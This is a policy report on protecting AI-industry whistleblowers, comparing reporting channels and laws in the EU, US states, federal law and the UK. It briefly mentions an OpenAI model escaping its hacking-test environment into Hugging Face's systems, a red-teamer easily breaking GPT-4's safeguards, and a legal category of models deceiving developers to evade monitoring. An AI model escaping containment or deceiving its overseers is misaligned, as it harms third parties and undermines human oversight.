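# Support for AI whistleblowers: regulator reporting channels, independent advice, and psychological and financial help

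## What AI insiders face when they want to report a danger

A whistleblower is someone who learns of suspected wrongdoing or danger through work and reports it to someone able to act on it. Banking, medicine and public administration have decades of experience with whistleblowing, but it is newer in artificial intelligence. A few companies build the most capable AI systems, and they do most of the work before a release out of public sight. The first person to notice that a model is dangerous, or that a company has skipped a safety test, will therefore probably be an AI insider: a current or former employee, a contractor, a supplier, or an outside evaluator whom the company has allowed to test a model.

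The Whistleblowing International Network's *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* distinguishes three kinds of whistleblowing by who receives the report. Internal reporting goes to someone within the company, such as a manager, a compliance office or the board. External reporting goes to a public authority, such as the sector's regulator. Public disclosure goes to anyone else, usually the press, though the network's definition also includes sharing a worry with a friend at another company.

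Most whistleblowers raise the matter with their employer first. Three quarters of those who received awards from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had done so, according to *AI Companies*, a campaign page by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin nonprofit that advises AI insiders. The figure may not hold for everyone who reports, because award winners are people whose tips succeeded.

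Retaliation is any harm an employer does to someone because they reported. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) lists dismissal, punitive transfers, harassment, reduced duties and withheld promotions as forms of retaliation, along with threats of any of these. Employers can also retaliate through lawsuits and blacklisting. It is hard to establish that the report was the reason for the harm, since a company that wants to punish someone can nearly always find another reason, and actions taken for legitimate reasons can look like punishment.

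Anonymity means that the authority receiving a report does not know who sent it, while confidentiality means that the authority knows and keeps the name secret. An anonymous reporter need not trust anyone's discretion, but investigators may struggle to ask follow-up questions or judge how the reporter got the information. Neither arrangement hides a person whose employer can work out the name from the content. *New AIWI Resource*, the AI Whistleblower Initiative's collection of cases from public sources, includes one in which OpenAI's security team reportedly built a version of ChatGPT with access to staff Slack messages, email and documents. The team compared news stories containing leaked information with that material to see which employees had had access to the information.

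### From first doubt to aftermath

Reporting a danger takes weeks at best and sometimes years, and the help a person needs changes along the way. Nathan Labenz went through the whole process in about three months in late 2022. He was part of an outside "red team", a group that attacks a system to find its faults, testing GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release. He told the story in *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, a 2025 episode of The Cognitive Revolution, the podcast he hosts. This is only his account, and he has since become a donor to AIWI.

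OpenAI gave the testers a version of GPT-4 that it expected to refuse harmful requests, and Labenz found the safeguards trivially easy to break. He did not think GPT-4 itself was very dangerous, but he worried that the model had improved quickly while its controls had improved little, and that no one at the company might be addressing this. His contacts at OpenAI would not tell him what standard the model had to meet before launch, or when it would launch. An insider who is unsure whether a problem is serious needs a technically competent outsider who can assess it, preferably without hearing any company secrets.

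Labenz looked for advice among friends who worked on AI safety, and one of them suggested OpenAI's board. Few insiders have friends like that. Karl Koch, AIWI's founder and the guest on the episode, described a former Google employee who had raised concerns about research misconduct and lost their job. The employee happened to have a friend who knew a lawyer with some background in whistleblowing law, and happened to have used the word "fraud" in internal emails, which Koch believes later gave grounds for legal protection. Google tried to have the case thrown out, failed, and settled. Insiders would depend less on luck if they could consult a specialist lawyer before sending the first email. What a client tells a lawyer to get legal advice is also privileged, meaning that an opponent in court generally cannot obtain it, unlike what the client tells a friend.

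Labenz told his contacts that he was going to the board, and then did so. The board member he reached said they were confident they could get access to GPT-4 if they wanted it, which he took as a bad sign. He had not thought of going to a regulator, and he says he would not have known whom to approach or whether they would understand. An insider who is ready to report needs to know where to send the report, and the person who receives it needs enough technical knowledge to follow it and must not answer to the people it concerns.

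Labenz waited three months and found even that hard. He remembers the question of what to do as consuming and "a little crazy making", and he caught himself imagining newspapers portraying him as a hero. He thinks he might have made a much worse decision if he had had one more source of stress in his life. Others often wait much longer. Koch, speaking from memory, said many disputes over retaliation last five to seven years. People in this position need an acknowledgement that their report arrived, a date by which they will hear more, and someone to talk to in the meantime. Ganz and Koch think the main reason people don't report is that they expect nothing to happen.

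OpenAI soon removed Labenz from the programme, saying he had discussed the matter with outsiders, which he admits. He had begun working with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and recalls being warned that OpenAI would consider whom METR worked with when it reviewed METR's access. A few weeks later OpenAI launched ChatGPT on a weaker model with better controls, and Labenz realised that the company had had better answers to his questions than it had been willing to give. A few candid answers might have resolved much of the matter before it reached the board.

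He had no salary or shares at stake, but Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla, depended on his job. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), Krupski won both of his legal cases, received about £10,000, and remains unemployed. In the last stage, whistleblowers need a legal defence, an income and a way back into work. AIWI notes that some change at the company followed in each of its six named cases, including Krupski's, but it picked those cases from more than 70 and most are famous. People whose reports went unnoticed seldom appear in such a collection.

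### What is different about AI companies

AI insiders may want to report a danger that breaks no law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study requested by California's governor, observes that whistleblower protections in many sectors centre on violations of the law. A company that releases a model without following its own published safety procedure creates an obvious risk but may have done nothing illegal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a case from the summer of 2026, when an OpenAI model broke out of the environment in which the company was testing its hacking skills and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If an employee had foreseen this and warned a government body, it is unclear whether current US law would have protected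 them. Coverage also differs between jurisdictions, and this uncertainty gives insiders a reason to keep quiet.

Insiders who report a danger may also put their finances at risk. Frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced models, give employees a large part of their pay in shares or share-like instruments, so an employee who falls out with the company can lose savings as well as income. When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an exit agreement that would have barred him from criticising the company for life. By refusing, he risked losing vested equity, meaning shares he had already earned. The AI Whistleblower Initiative estimates that this equity was worth roughly $2 million, or 85% of his family's net worth.

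After the press took up the story in May 2024, OpenAI dropped the clauses from future contracts and released former employees from existing ones, except where the obligation was mutual, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative. It adds that Anthropic removed similar terms from its standard agreements. Kokotajlo exposed a contract rather than a dangerous model, but the episode is still the best evidence of how much silence can be worth to an AI company. It also shows how little the law had to do with the outcome. OpenAI changed course because of the publicity, and Kokotajlo could not have known beforehand that it would.

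Broad confidentiality agreements reach further than non-disparagement clauses because they bind current employees. In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that such agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" and that ordinary whistleblower law did not help, because it deals with illegal acts and many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies for a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with the relevant expertise. The following month OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC.

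Ganz and Koch point out that non-citizens make up a large part of the AI workforce in the United States and that many need an employer-sponsored visa to stay. Dismissal can force them to leave the country, and pursuing a retaliation claim from abroad is difficult. An adviser who knows employment law but not immigration law will miss what these clients fear most.

The industry is also small, so a hiring manager may well know the whistleblower's last manager. Koch guesses that a few thousand people worldwide are in a position to see the most serious problems, and he and Labenz expect that only dozens will ever seriously consider raising an alarm. A company that dislikes the conduct of outside evaluators can refuse them access to its next model, and Koch is not sure that evaluators are allowed to use the companies' internal reporting channels. The record on blacklisting is mixed, though. Two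 signatories of the 2024 letter who had worked at OpenAI, William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, now work at Anthropic, and a third, Jacob Hilton, runs the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. But thirteen people signed that letter together, which put them in a stronger position than one person acting alone.

The last difficulty affects safety staff, whose ordinary work is to find and report faults. US lawyers call statements that an employee makes as part of the job "duty speech". Ganz and Koch warn that states do not protect it consistently, which lets an employer argue that the person was merely doing the job. Safety staff also find it harder to know when to call a lawyer, because a researcher who routinely files risk memos has no particular reason to see the next one as whistleblowing.

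A dismissal at OpenAI shows how hard it can be to tell whether a firing is retaliation. In January 2026 the company fired Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy. She had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT, which chief executive Sam Altman had announced the previous October, according to TechSpot's account of the Wall Street Journal's original report. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. Beiermeister told the Journal that the allegation was "absolutely false", as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*.

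Sayidali and colleagues, who add that she had raised child-safety concerns, present the case as part of a pattern of silencing. The public facts do not establish this. The timing could reflect a pretext or a coincidence, because a head of product policy will have objected to something in the weeks before almost any dismissal. They concede that almost no one could prove retaliation here. Her coworkers cannot tell either, so they have to decide what to do with their own concerns without knowing whether she was dismissed for raising hers.

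### What insiders say about their options

The most direct evidence on how insiders view reporting a danger comes from a survey AIWI ran in 2025. AIWI campaigns for whistleblower protection and offers support services, so it has an interest in finding that insiders lack both. It sent a separate survey link for each AI company through its own network, collected no names, and later added a public call for responses. AIWI asked respondents how confident they were in their own judgement of risks and in government, and how well they knew support organisations and their employer's reporting policy.

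Koch gave interim results on The Cognitive Revolution while the survey was still open:

- About half of respondents had low confidence in their ability to assess a risk.
- All of them were "not very" or "not at all" confident that government would understand a concern or act on it.
- Over 90% could not name a single organisation that supports whistleblowers.
- 55% worked at companies that claim to have an internal whistleblowing policy, yet did not know that it existed or where to find it. The vast majority had received no training on it.

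Koch presented these percentages without saying how many people responded. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) also cites the survey, but its footnote gives only the year and the population, so "100%" could mean six people or sixty. Recruitment is another weakness, because people within reach of a whistleblowing charity's network are probably more worried, and more distrustful of their employers, than the average engineer. That bias makes one result more believable, since if even they could not name a support organisation, their colleagues are unlikely to do better. The answers about government also predate November 2025, when the European Commission's AI Office opened a reporting channel specifically for AI. Several respondents had asked for such a channel, and one wanted to be sure that using it was "both authorized and appropriate".

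AIWI has since designed a second survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. The survey is open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. AIWI screens out impostors by asking trivial questions that only someone inside the industry could answer and by checking how respondents move through the form. It promises to collect no metadata, but says on the same page that it monitors "metadata on survey completion". A cautious insider would notice that these statements are hard to reconcile. AIWI plans to publish a report on the results.

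### The campaign for published policies

An easy way to inform insiders who do not know their employer's whistleblowing policy is to publish it. In July 2025 the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) and a coalition of scholars and nonprofits started a campaign called Publish Your Policies. In its press release, AIWI (2025) named Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral as companies that had not published theirs, and OpenAI as the exception. AIWI has been inconsistent about OpenAI's motive. It says in the campaign that OpenAI published only after the scandal over non-disparagement clauses, but in its own case file it dates the policy to April 2024, a month before the scandal broke.

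The campaign grades transparency in levels. At Level 0, a company says it has a policy and gives a contact address. At Level 1, it publishes the policy itself, including whom it covers, how investigations run, the deadlines and the routes of appeal. At Level 2, it also publishes results, such as the number of reports, complaints of retaliation, and the share of whistleblowers who later left. In the AI Whistleblower Initiative's table, all six companies reached Level 0, only OpenAI reached Level 1, and none reached Level 2.

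A former insider told AIWI that managers were automatically notified when an employee took the training on internal whistleblowing. Publishing information about whistleblowing lets employees read it at home without alerting their managers.

The companies' response has been uneven. One company, which AIWI has not named, sent it a cease-and-desist letter, The Information reported in 2026. The same article reported that OpenAI updated its whistleblower policy after Anthropic took similar steps, so AIWI's table may be out of date. In private questionnaires, four companies told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety, that they explicitly protect people who report in good faith without being certain that a violation occurred. Outsiders can check these answers only if the companies publish their policies.

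AIWI grades policies on openness rather than quality, and a published policy can still describe a weak system. Koch thinks OpenAI's policy reads well but could lead an employee to take risks without realising it. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* identifies a more basic flaw: OpenAI's reporting channels run through its legal team, which would have to defend the company if a report led to a dispute.

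## Choosing the authority that receives reports

In 2022 Nathan Labenz would not have known which regulator to approach. An AI insider can now choose from several, but they differ in what they can do with a report and whether the law protects the person who sends it. Three tests help to compare them.

First, the authority must be responsible for the kind of problem the insider has seen. A data protection regulator can investigate a leak of user records, but it will probably turn away a report that a model gives good advice on making pathogens. Second, the authority must be able to make the company hand over documents and to act on what it finds, for instance by fining the company or ordering it to withdraw a model. Without the documents, it has only the insider's account and the company's. Third, the law must forbid the employer to retaliate against this insider for reporting this problem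 to this authority.

An attorney general can accept a tip from anyone on any subject, but the statute against retaliation covers only certain workers and subjects. This difference is easy to miss because an authority that invites reports also seems to promise safety.

The last column of the table compares the position of an engineer working in each place who faces the same hard case. She finds out that her company has released a model without running a test that its own safety policy requires. Nobody has been harmed, and she cannot point to a law that the company has clearly broken.

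| Authority | Remit | Power | Whom the law protects | The engineer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Office | Breaches of the AI Act by makers of general-purpose models | Demand documents, test models, restrict or recall them, fine up to 3% of turnover | Employees, contractors, suppliers' staff, former staff, applicants | Probably protected |
| California Attorney General | Breaches of SB 53, catastrophic risks | Subpoena; sue for up to $1 million per violation | Safety staff under SB 53; other employees under general law | Protected if the test is in a large developer's published framework |
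| California Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incidents | Collect reports and pass them on | Employees, under general law only | Wrong address unless an incident has happened |
| New York Attorney General | Illegal conduct generally; the RAISE Act from 1 January 2027 | Subpoena; sue for up to $1 million, then $3 million | Employees, former employees, individual contractors | Probably protected, usually only if she tells her employer first |
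| Illinois Attorney General | State law generally | Investigate and sue | Employees | Protected if she believes the danger is substantial and specific |
| US Securities and Exchange Commission | Deception of investors | Subpoena, fines | People who report to it in writing | Protected only if she reports that investors were misled |
| United Kingdom | No specialist authority | None specific to frontier AI | Employees and other workers | Protected inside the company, uncertain outside it |

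### The EU AI Office

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, does best on the three tests. Under the EU's AI Act, a company whose model poses "systemic risk" must evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, require the company to restrict or recall it, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its remit does not cover all AI, so a report about a hospital's diagnostic software would normally belong with a national authority.

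From 2 August 2026, the same day those powers took effect, the Whistleblower Directive covers reports of AI Act breaches. The Directive sets minimum rules for protecting whistleblowers in all member states. The AI Office had opened its reporting channel in November 2025, so for about nine months the Directive protected reports made there only if they also concerned another area of EU law, such as product safety or data protection.

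The Directive protects more kinds of people than any of the American laws. It covers employees, the self-employed, contractors' and suppliers' staff, shareholders, volunteers, former workers and job applicants, as well as colleagues and relatives who might suffer for the report, so an outside evaluator would normally qualify. Reporters need reasonable grounds to believe their information is true, and they may go straight to the authority without telling the employer. If the employer then punishes them, it has to prove it had other reasons.

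The engineer in the hard case has a good argument that the Directive covers her report. The Directive defines a breach to include conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules, even if it is not strictly unlawful, and it protects reports of reasonable suspicions as well as certainties. The AI Act requires proper evaluation of the model, and skipping a safety test looks like a failure to do that. Her argument is weaker if the model falls below the systemic-risk category or if the company ran another test it considers equivalent.

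If she loses her job anyway, the AI Office cannot reinstate her. Her protection comes from the national law that implements the Directive, so an engineer in Paris would have to go to a French court. The Directive also protects some people who go to the press, for example after an authority has failed to act in time. Ganz and Koch, whose guide is about American law, advise against asking for such protection in the United States because it would be unprecedented.

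### California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties, including publishing and following a "frontier AI framework", which explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. California's Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

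The duty to comply largely resolves the hard case, because a large developer breaks state law if it skips a test that is part of its published framework.

SB 53 protects only "covered employees", defined as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A member of the evaluation team qualifies, but an infrastructure engineer who comes across the missing test probably doesn't, and neither does a contractor. California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects any employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the employer broke a state or federal law. Breaking the framework now violates state law, so the infrastructure engineer can rely on the older statute, but the contractor still has no comparable protection.

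Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two states, points out that SB 53 protects covered employees who report a violation of the Act itself. Sayidali and colleagues criticise the Act for protecting safety disclosures only when the risk is catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, but that limit applies only to disclosures about danger. The protection for reporting violations matters more for the engineer, because she can show that a test is missing much more easily than she can show that fifty people might die.

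She could still fail if the missing test came from an internal checklist, or from a policy on a subject unrelated to catastrophic risk, such as self-harm. The company might also have changed its framework. It has 30 days to publish and justify a material change, so an employee may mistake a change that hasn't been published yet for a violation. The law requires only reasonable cause, which should cover an honest mistake of this kind, but she would be wise to save a dated copy of the published framework before she reports.

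The Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, runs the system through which developers and members of the public report "critical safety incidents". However, SB 53's own ban on retaliation does not list the office among the recipients it covers, which are the Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. An employee who reports to the office therefore has to rely on the general statute for protection. The office also cannot fine anybody. A safety concern should therefore go to the Attorney General, with a copy to the Office of Emergency Services if an incident has already happened.

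An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Once she shows that her report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action for legitimate reasons. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* adds that courts may award lawyers' fees and issue injunctions, which an appeal does not suspend. An injunction that keeps her employed during the lawsuit may help her more than compensation years later.

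The penalty for the underlying breach is small, however. Ganz and Koch write that AI companies often have annual revenue of more than $5 billion. For a company with $5 billion in revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.02% of a year's revenue, while the EU's 3% would be $150 million.

### New York

On 17 September 2026, New York Attorney General Letitia James issued an alert asking workers to report dangerous or illegal conduct at AI companies to her office. *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026), a local news report, says that anyone with relevant inside knowledge can use the office's whistleblower portal and can do so anonymously. The alert mentioned no particular company or investigation.

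Her office could already act on such reports without an AI statute. Mondaq lists laws the office can use, including New York's SHIELD Act, which requires reasonable data security, and the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which deals with hacking. Existing law may therefore apply if an employee warns that a model might break into other companies' systems, as an OpenAI model did at Hugging Face in the summer.

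On 17 November James announced a team to handle these matters, the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit. It sits in her office's Economic Justice Division and will lead enforcement of the state's AI laws, develop policy proposals and give other investigators in the office technical help, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). It may be the first state enforcement team in the country to work only on AI. At the end of November the unit was still hiring, and the posts were for attorneys, according to Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026). Attorneys can tell whether a company broke a rule, but someone will also have to judge whether evaluation results are alarming.

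The unit's main tool will be the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows SB 53 closely. Under the enacted text, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework. If it fails to comply, the Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The Act also forbids materially false statements about compliance. A company that skipped a test and then published a report saying it had followed its framework could therefore have committed two violations.

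The enacted RAISE Act does not protect employees from retaliation, although the bill had a clause that did so in May 2025, according to Whistleblower Network News' *New York’s Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* (2025). Cooley says the March 2026 amendments removed the clause, while MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* attributes the removal to an earlier amendment. The March amendments dropped a ban on releasing models that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York can therefore punish a developer under RAISE for ignoring its own framework, but the act does not forbid releasing a model merely because it is dangerous.

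Insiders in New York are protected by section 740 of the state's Labor Law rather than by RAISE, which leaves rights under other laws intact. Section 740 covers employees, former employees and individual contractors who report a violation of law or a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The engineer can report such a danger today, and from January she can also report that the company broke RAISE. Remedies include reinstatement, back pay and, for wilful retaliation, punitive damages.

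Section 740 normally requires an employee to make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor, and to give the employer a reasonable chance to fix the problem, before going to a public body. The alert could lead people to overlook this condition. Exceptions apply, for instance, when the danger is imminent and serious, when she reasonably expects the employer to destroy evidence, or when she reasonably believes that her supervisor already knows and will do nothing. Someone who goes straight to the portal should be able to say which exception applies. An anonymous reporter should consider this too, in case her employer identifies her.

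RAISE also sets up an office in New York's Department of Financial Services where members of the public will be able to report critical safety incidents. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* identifies it as the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). Under the Act, the office "shall" review incident reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public. Most kinds of incident on the Act's list also require that someone has already been harmed. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that increases catastrophic risk. The engineer in the hard case has seen a missing test rather than an incident, so she should write to the Attorney General.

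### Illinois

Illinois has also passed a law on frontier models, which Crowell & Moring group with the California and New York laws as a de facto national standard for safety and incident reporting. Insiders there do not have to rely on that law for protection, because since January 2025 the general Illinois Whistleblower Act has covered employees who tell a government agency or a supervisor about something they believe in good faith is unlawful or poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety.

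Sayidali and colleagues write that most states protect only reports of illegality, and they name New York as the exception. Illinois is another exception, and its statute does not require an employee to tell her employer first. The engineer can rely on its protection for reports of danger whether or not skipping the test broke the frontier law. The Illinois Attorney General can investigate and sue over retaliation. It is less clear who will assess the technical side of her report, since Illinois has no counterpart to the ASSET Unit.

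### US federal law

No federal statute specifically protects AI insiders. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill that would, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a violation of federal law in the development or use of AI, a security weakness that could let outsiders steal the technology, or a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger. It would also stop employers from forcing these disputes into private arbitration. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that insiders would have six years to file a claim under the bill.

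The bill was still pending on 5 November 2026. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of a vote. In late September, Grassley tried to pass the bill itself by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then must be reintroduced.

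If the bill passed, the engineer would still have to show more than a broken policy, because the bill protects reports of danger and of federal violations. The danger must be "substantial and specific", a standard federal employees have worked under for decades. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), a federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. An insider can use those questions to draft her report. "We skipped the bioweapons test" gives little information on any of them, but she could address all three by adding that "the previous model came close to the limit on this test, and the new one is stronger and already public".

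The bill would protect people who report to federal agencies or Congress, but it would not create an agency to investigate frontier AI.

A rival proposal might do more about this but could also remove some existing state rules. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act in June 2026. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), the draft would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo audits twice a year and report critical incidents to federal regulators, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. It has its own whistleblower protections but would also override state laws on AI model development for three years. Statutes such as New York's section 740 would probably survive because they regulate employment, but the state duty to comply with a published framework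 might not. If it did not, the engineer's position would depend on whether the federal replacement made frameworks equally binding.

The SEC, which polices what companies tell investors, may for now be the most useful federal authority for an AI insider. A report belongs there if a company misled investors about something important to their decision. This can apply to private companies too, if they sell shares to raise money. Legal 500 gives the example of "AI washing", or exaggerating one's use of AI, and the SEC has settled charges against two investment advisers for it. The SEC also forbids companies to use confidentiality agreements to stop people from reporting to it. OpenAI whistleblowers filed a complaint about such agreements in 2024.

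The engineer could use this route if her company had told investors that it tests every model according to its policy. She would have to explain why an investor would care, and the SEC would investigate the statement rather than the model. She would also need to report to the SEC first. Under a 2018 Supreme Court ruling, the Dodd-Frank Act protects only people who reported to the SEC before the retaliation. It does not protect an employee of a private AI company who tells her manager first and loses her job the next day, although New York law practically requires her to start with her manager. A lawyer has to reconcile these rules before the engineer raises her concern with anyone.

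### The United Kingdom

British law protects a wide range of concerns but gives AI insiders no obvious place to take them. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, a worker can make a protected disclosure about a criminal offence, a breach of a legal obligation or a danger to anyone's health or safety, among other things, if she reasonably believes the disclosure is in the public interest. The danger need not be illegal, so the engineer could be protected in raising the missing test with her employer if she reasonably believes the release endangers people. A tribunal can award compensation without an upper limit.

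Workers who report outside the company usually go to a "prescribed person", one of more than 90 bodies on an official list, each covering its own subjects. The list appears to have no entry for the safety of frontier AI. The Information Commissioner covers data protection, and the Health and Safety Executive covers dangers to the public from work activities, which a lawyer might stretch to include releasing a model. The AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the government and would understand the report best, is not on the list and has no power to compel a company to do anything. Members of Parliament are prescribed persons too, but only for subjects that another body on the list already covers.

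To report to a prescribed person, the worker must also reasonably believe that her allegation is substantially true. She doesn't have to show this when she tells her employer. Someone who knows that a test is missing, but not whether another team ran it, may not meet this standard.

The government is consulting on changes to whistleblowing law until 8 January 2027. It is asking whether the existing categories of wrongdoing adequately cover risks from AI to public safety, national security and critical infrastructure, according to Withers' *The UK Government Consults On Potential Changes To Whistleblowing Law* (2026). It is also asking whether the "substantially true" rule deters people from going to regulators, and whether the law should cover more groups. The government thinks some self-employed people may have a strong case for being covered, which could help independent evaluators.

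The question about categories is worth answering, particularly for threats to national security or infrastructure that don't directly endanger anyone's health. But a new category would help the engineer little if she still had nobody to report to. Respondents who care about AI could do more by asking for a suitable prescribed person. Ministers can amend the list of prescribed persons by order, without a new Act of Parliament.

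### Reporting across borders

AI companies sell the same model in many countries, and an authority may be able to act on information from anywhere. RAISE covers any frontier model developed, deployed or operated even partly in New York, so an engineer in Seattle could send James a useful report about a model available in New York. But a whistleblower's protection usually depends on where they work.

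An engineer at Google DeepMind in London might tell the EU AI Office about a model on the European market. The AI Office can investigate, but a dispute with her employer would normally go to a British tribunal. The AI Office is not a prescribed person, so British law would treat her report much like a disclosure to any other outsider. She would have to show that it was reasonable in the circumstances to make the report, and usually that she had already raised the matter or had good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up.

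An engineer in San Francisco would have a similar problem if she reported to regulators in Brussels. SB 53 protects reports to California's Attorney General and to federal authorities but does not mention foreign ones. She could also face a risk under American trade secret law. The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity to people who disclose a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of law. That immunity doesn't cover disclosures to foreign officials. An insider who wants a foreign regulator to know something should usually report first to an authority named in her own country's law, and should ask a lawyer before sending documents abroad.

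Location matters differently to people on work visas. New York's section 740 counts a threat to contact the immigration authorities as retaliation, but no state can let someone stay in the country after she loses her job. Ganz and Koch propose giving whistleblowers temporary permission to remain if there is reasonable cause to believe that what they reported happened, but only the federal government could grant that permission. Until it does, a visa holder's best hope in California may be an early injunction that keeps her employed.

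### A new office or an existing one

A government without a good authority to receive reports can create an office for AI whistleblowers, give the task to an existing regulator, or set up a single authority for whistleblowers from all industries.

The argument for a specialised office is that AI reports are hard to understand and easy to misfile. In *How an AI Hotline Could Help AGs Effectively Govern AI*, Frazier (2026) argues for a standalone AI hotline. He says that officials need precise, AI-specific information and must get it to the right people, and that an addition to an existing complaints system would do this badly. But his proposal is meant for millions of consumers, whereas there are perhaps a few dozen potential AI whistleblowers. An office that received a handful of reports a year would struggle to keep good investigators or get much practice at protecting identities. With so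 few people reporting, an employer that learned of an investigation might also guess who had prompted it.

A general whistleblowing authority would have plenty of experience handling reports. It could advise people who do not know which regulator to approach and hold other bodies to their deadlines. British campaigners have long asked for an Office of the Whistleblower that would receive disclosures and direct them to the right prescribed person. The government's initial view is that this is unnecessary, and it is asking whether an AI-assisted tool for finding the right body would be more proportionate. Neither the office nor the tool would help much with frontier AI while the list of prescribed persons includes no suitable body. A general authority would also have to pass technical reports to someone else, and each transfer gives more people access to the whistleblower's identity.

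An existing regulator is the best choice if it has both knowledge of AI and power over the companies. The AI Office comes closest to having both. New York is trying something similar by adding a specialist unit to an office that already has investigators and a portal. Both can act on what they learn without waiting for another body. The SEC offers a model for how to organize this internally, since its Office of the Whistleblower is part of an agency with its own enforcement staff.

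An existing regulator can have a conflict of interest. It may not welcome a report that a company deceived it, or that it missed something in documents it had reviewed. A body that depends on companies' goodwill for access to their models, as the AI Security Institute does, might worry about losing that access if it acted on a tip. Staff who receive a report that reflects badly on their own agency should therefore be able to take it to an inspector or another authority.

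A different weakness of attorneys general is that their priorities can change at an election. According to Legal 500, thirteen new state attorneys general will take office in January 2027. Some of them campaigned on AI safety, but their successors may not. James set up the ASSET Unit herself, so a later attorney general could close it. To help insiders trust such a unit for longer, a legislature could write it into law, with a budget and a requirement to employ technical staff.

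## Building a mailbox that protects the reporter's identity

An AI insider who has chosen an authority still has to reach it without her employer finding out. On 24 November 2025 the EU AI Office opened the AI Act Whistleblower Tool, an online mailbox meant to make this possible. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) describes it as the world's first AI-specific reporting channel. AIWI advised the AI Office as the office drafted the channel's policies, so it is not a neutral source.

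The Whistleblower Directive has detailed rules for such a mailbox. The rules bind member states, not the AI Office, but according to AIWI the office voluntarily adopted the Directive's confidentiality standards, which no EU-level body had done before.

### The public page

An insider reading the public page will first want to know whether the mailbox is meant for her. The European Commission says its whistleblower tool is for people "professionally connected" to providers of general-purpose AI models, or of AI systems that the AI Office supervises. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025), a news report quoting the Commission's FAQ, lists current and former employees, self-employed collaborators, shareholders and members of a company's governing bodies. AIWI adds contractors and suppliers, which should cover most outside evaluators.

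The Commission is less clear about deployers, the companies that use an AI system. Its page on the whistleblower tool mentions only providers, but its page on complaints lists people connected to "providers or deployers" as eligible. *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, a notice from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, also includes deployers of systems that the AI Office supervises. The AI Office could clarify this in one sentence. Until it does, someone at a deployer can ask the office anonymously, because it has no way to check where anonymous writers work.

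The page should also invite reports on a wide range of subjects. The AI Office invites reports of practices that may breach the AI Act and of anything else that could endanger fundamental rights, health or public trust. The engineer who knows of a missing safety test can therefore describe what she saw without working out which article it violates.

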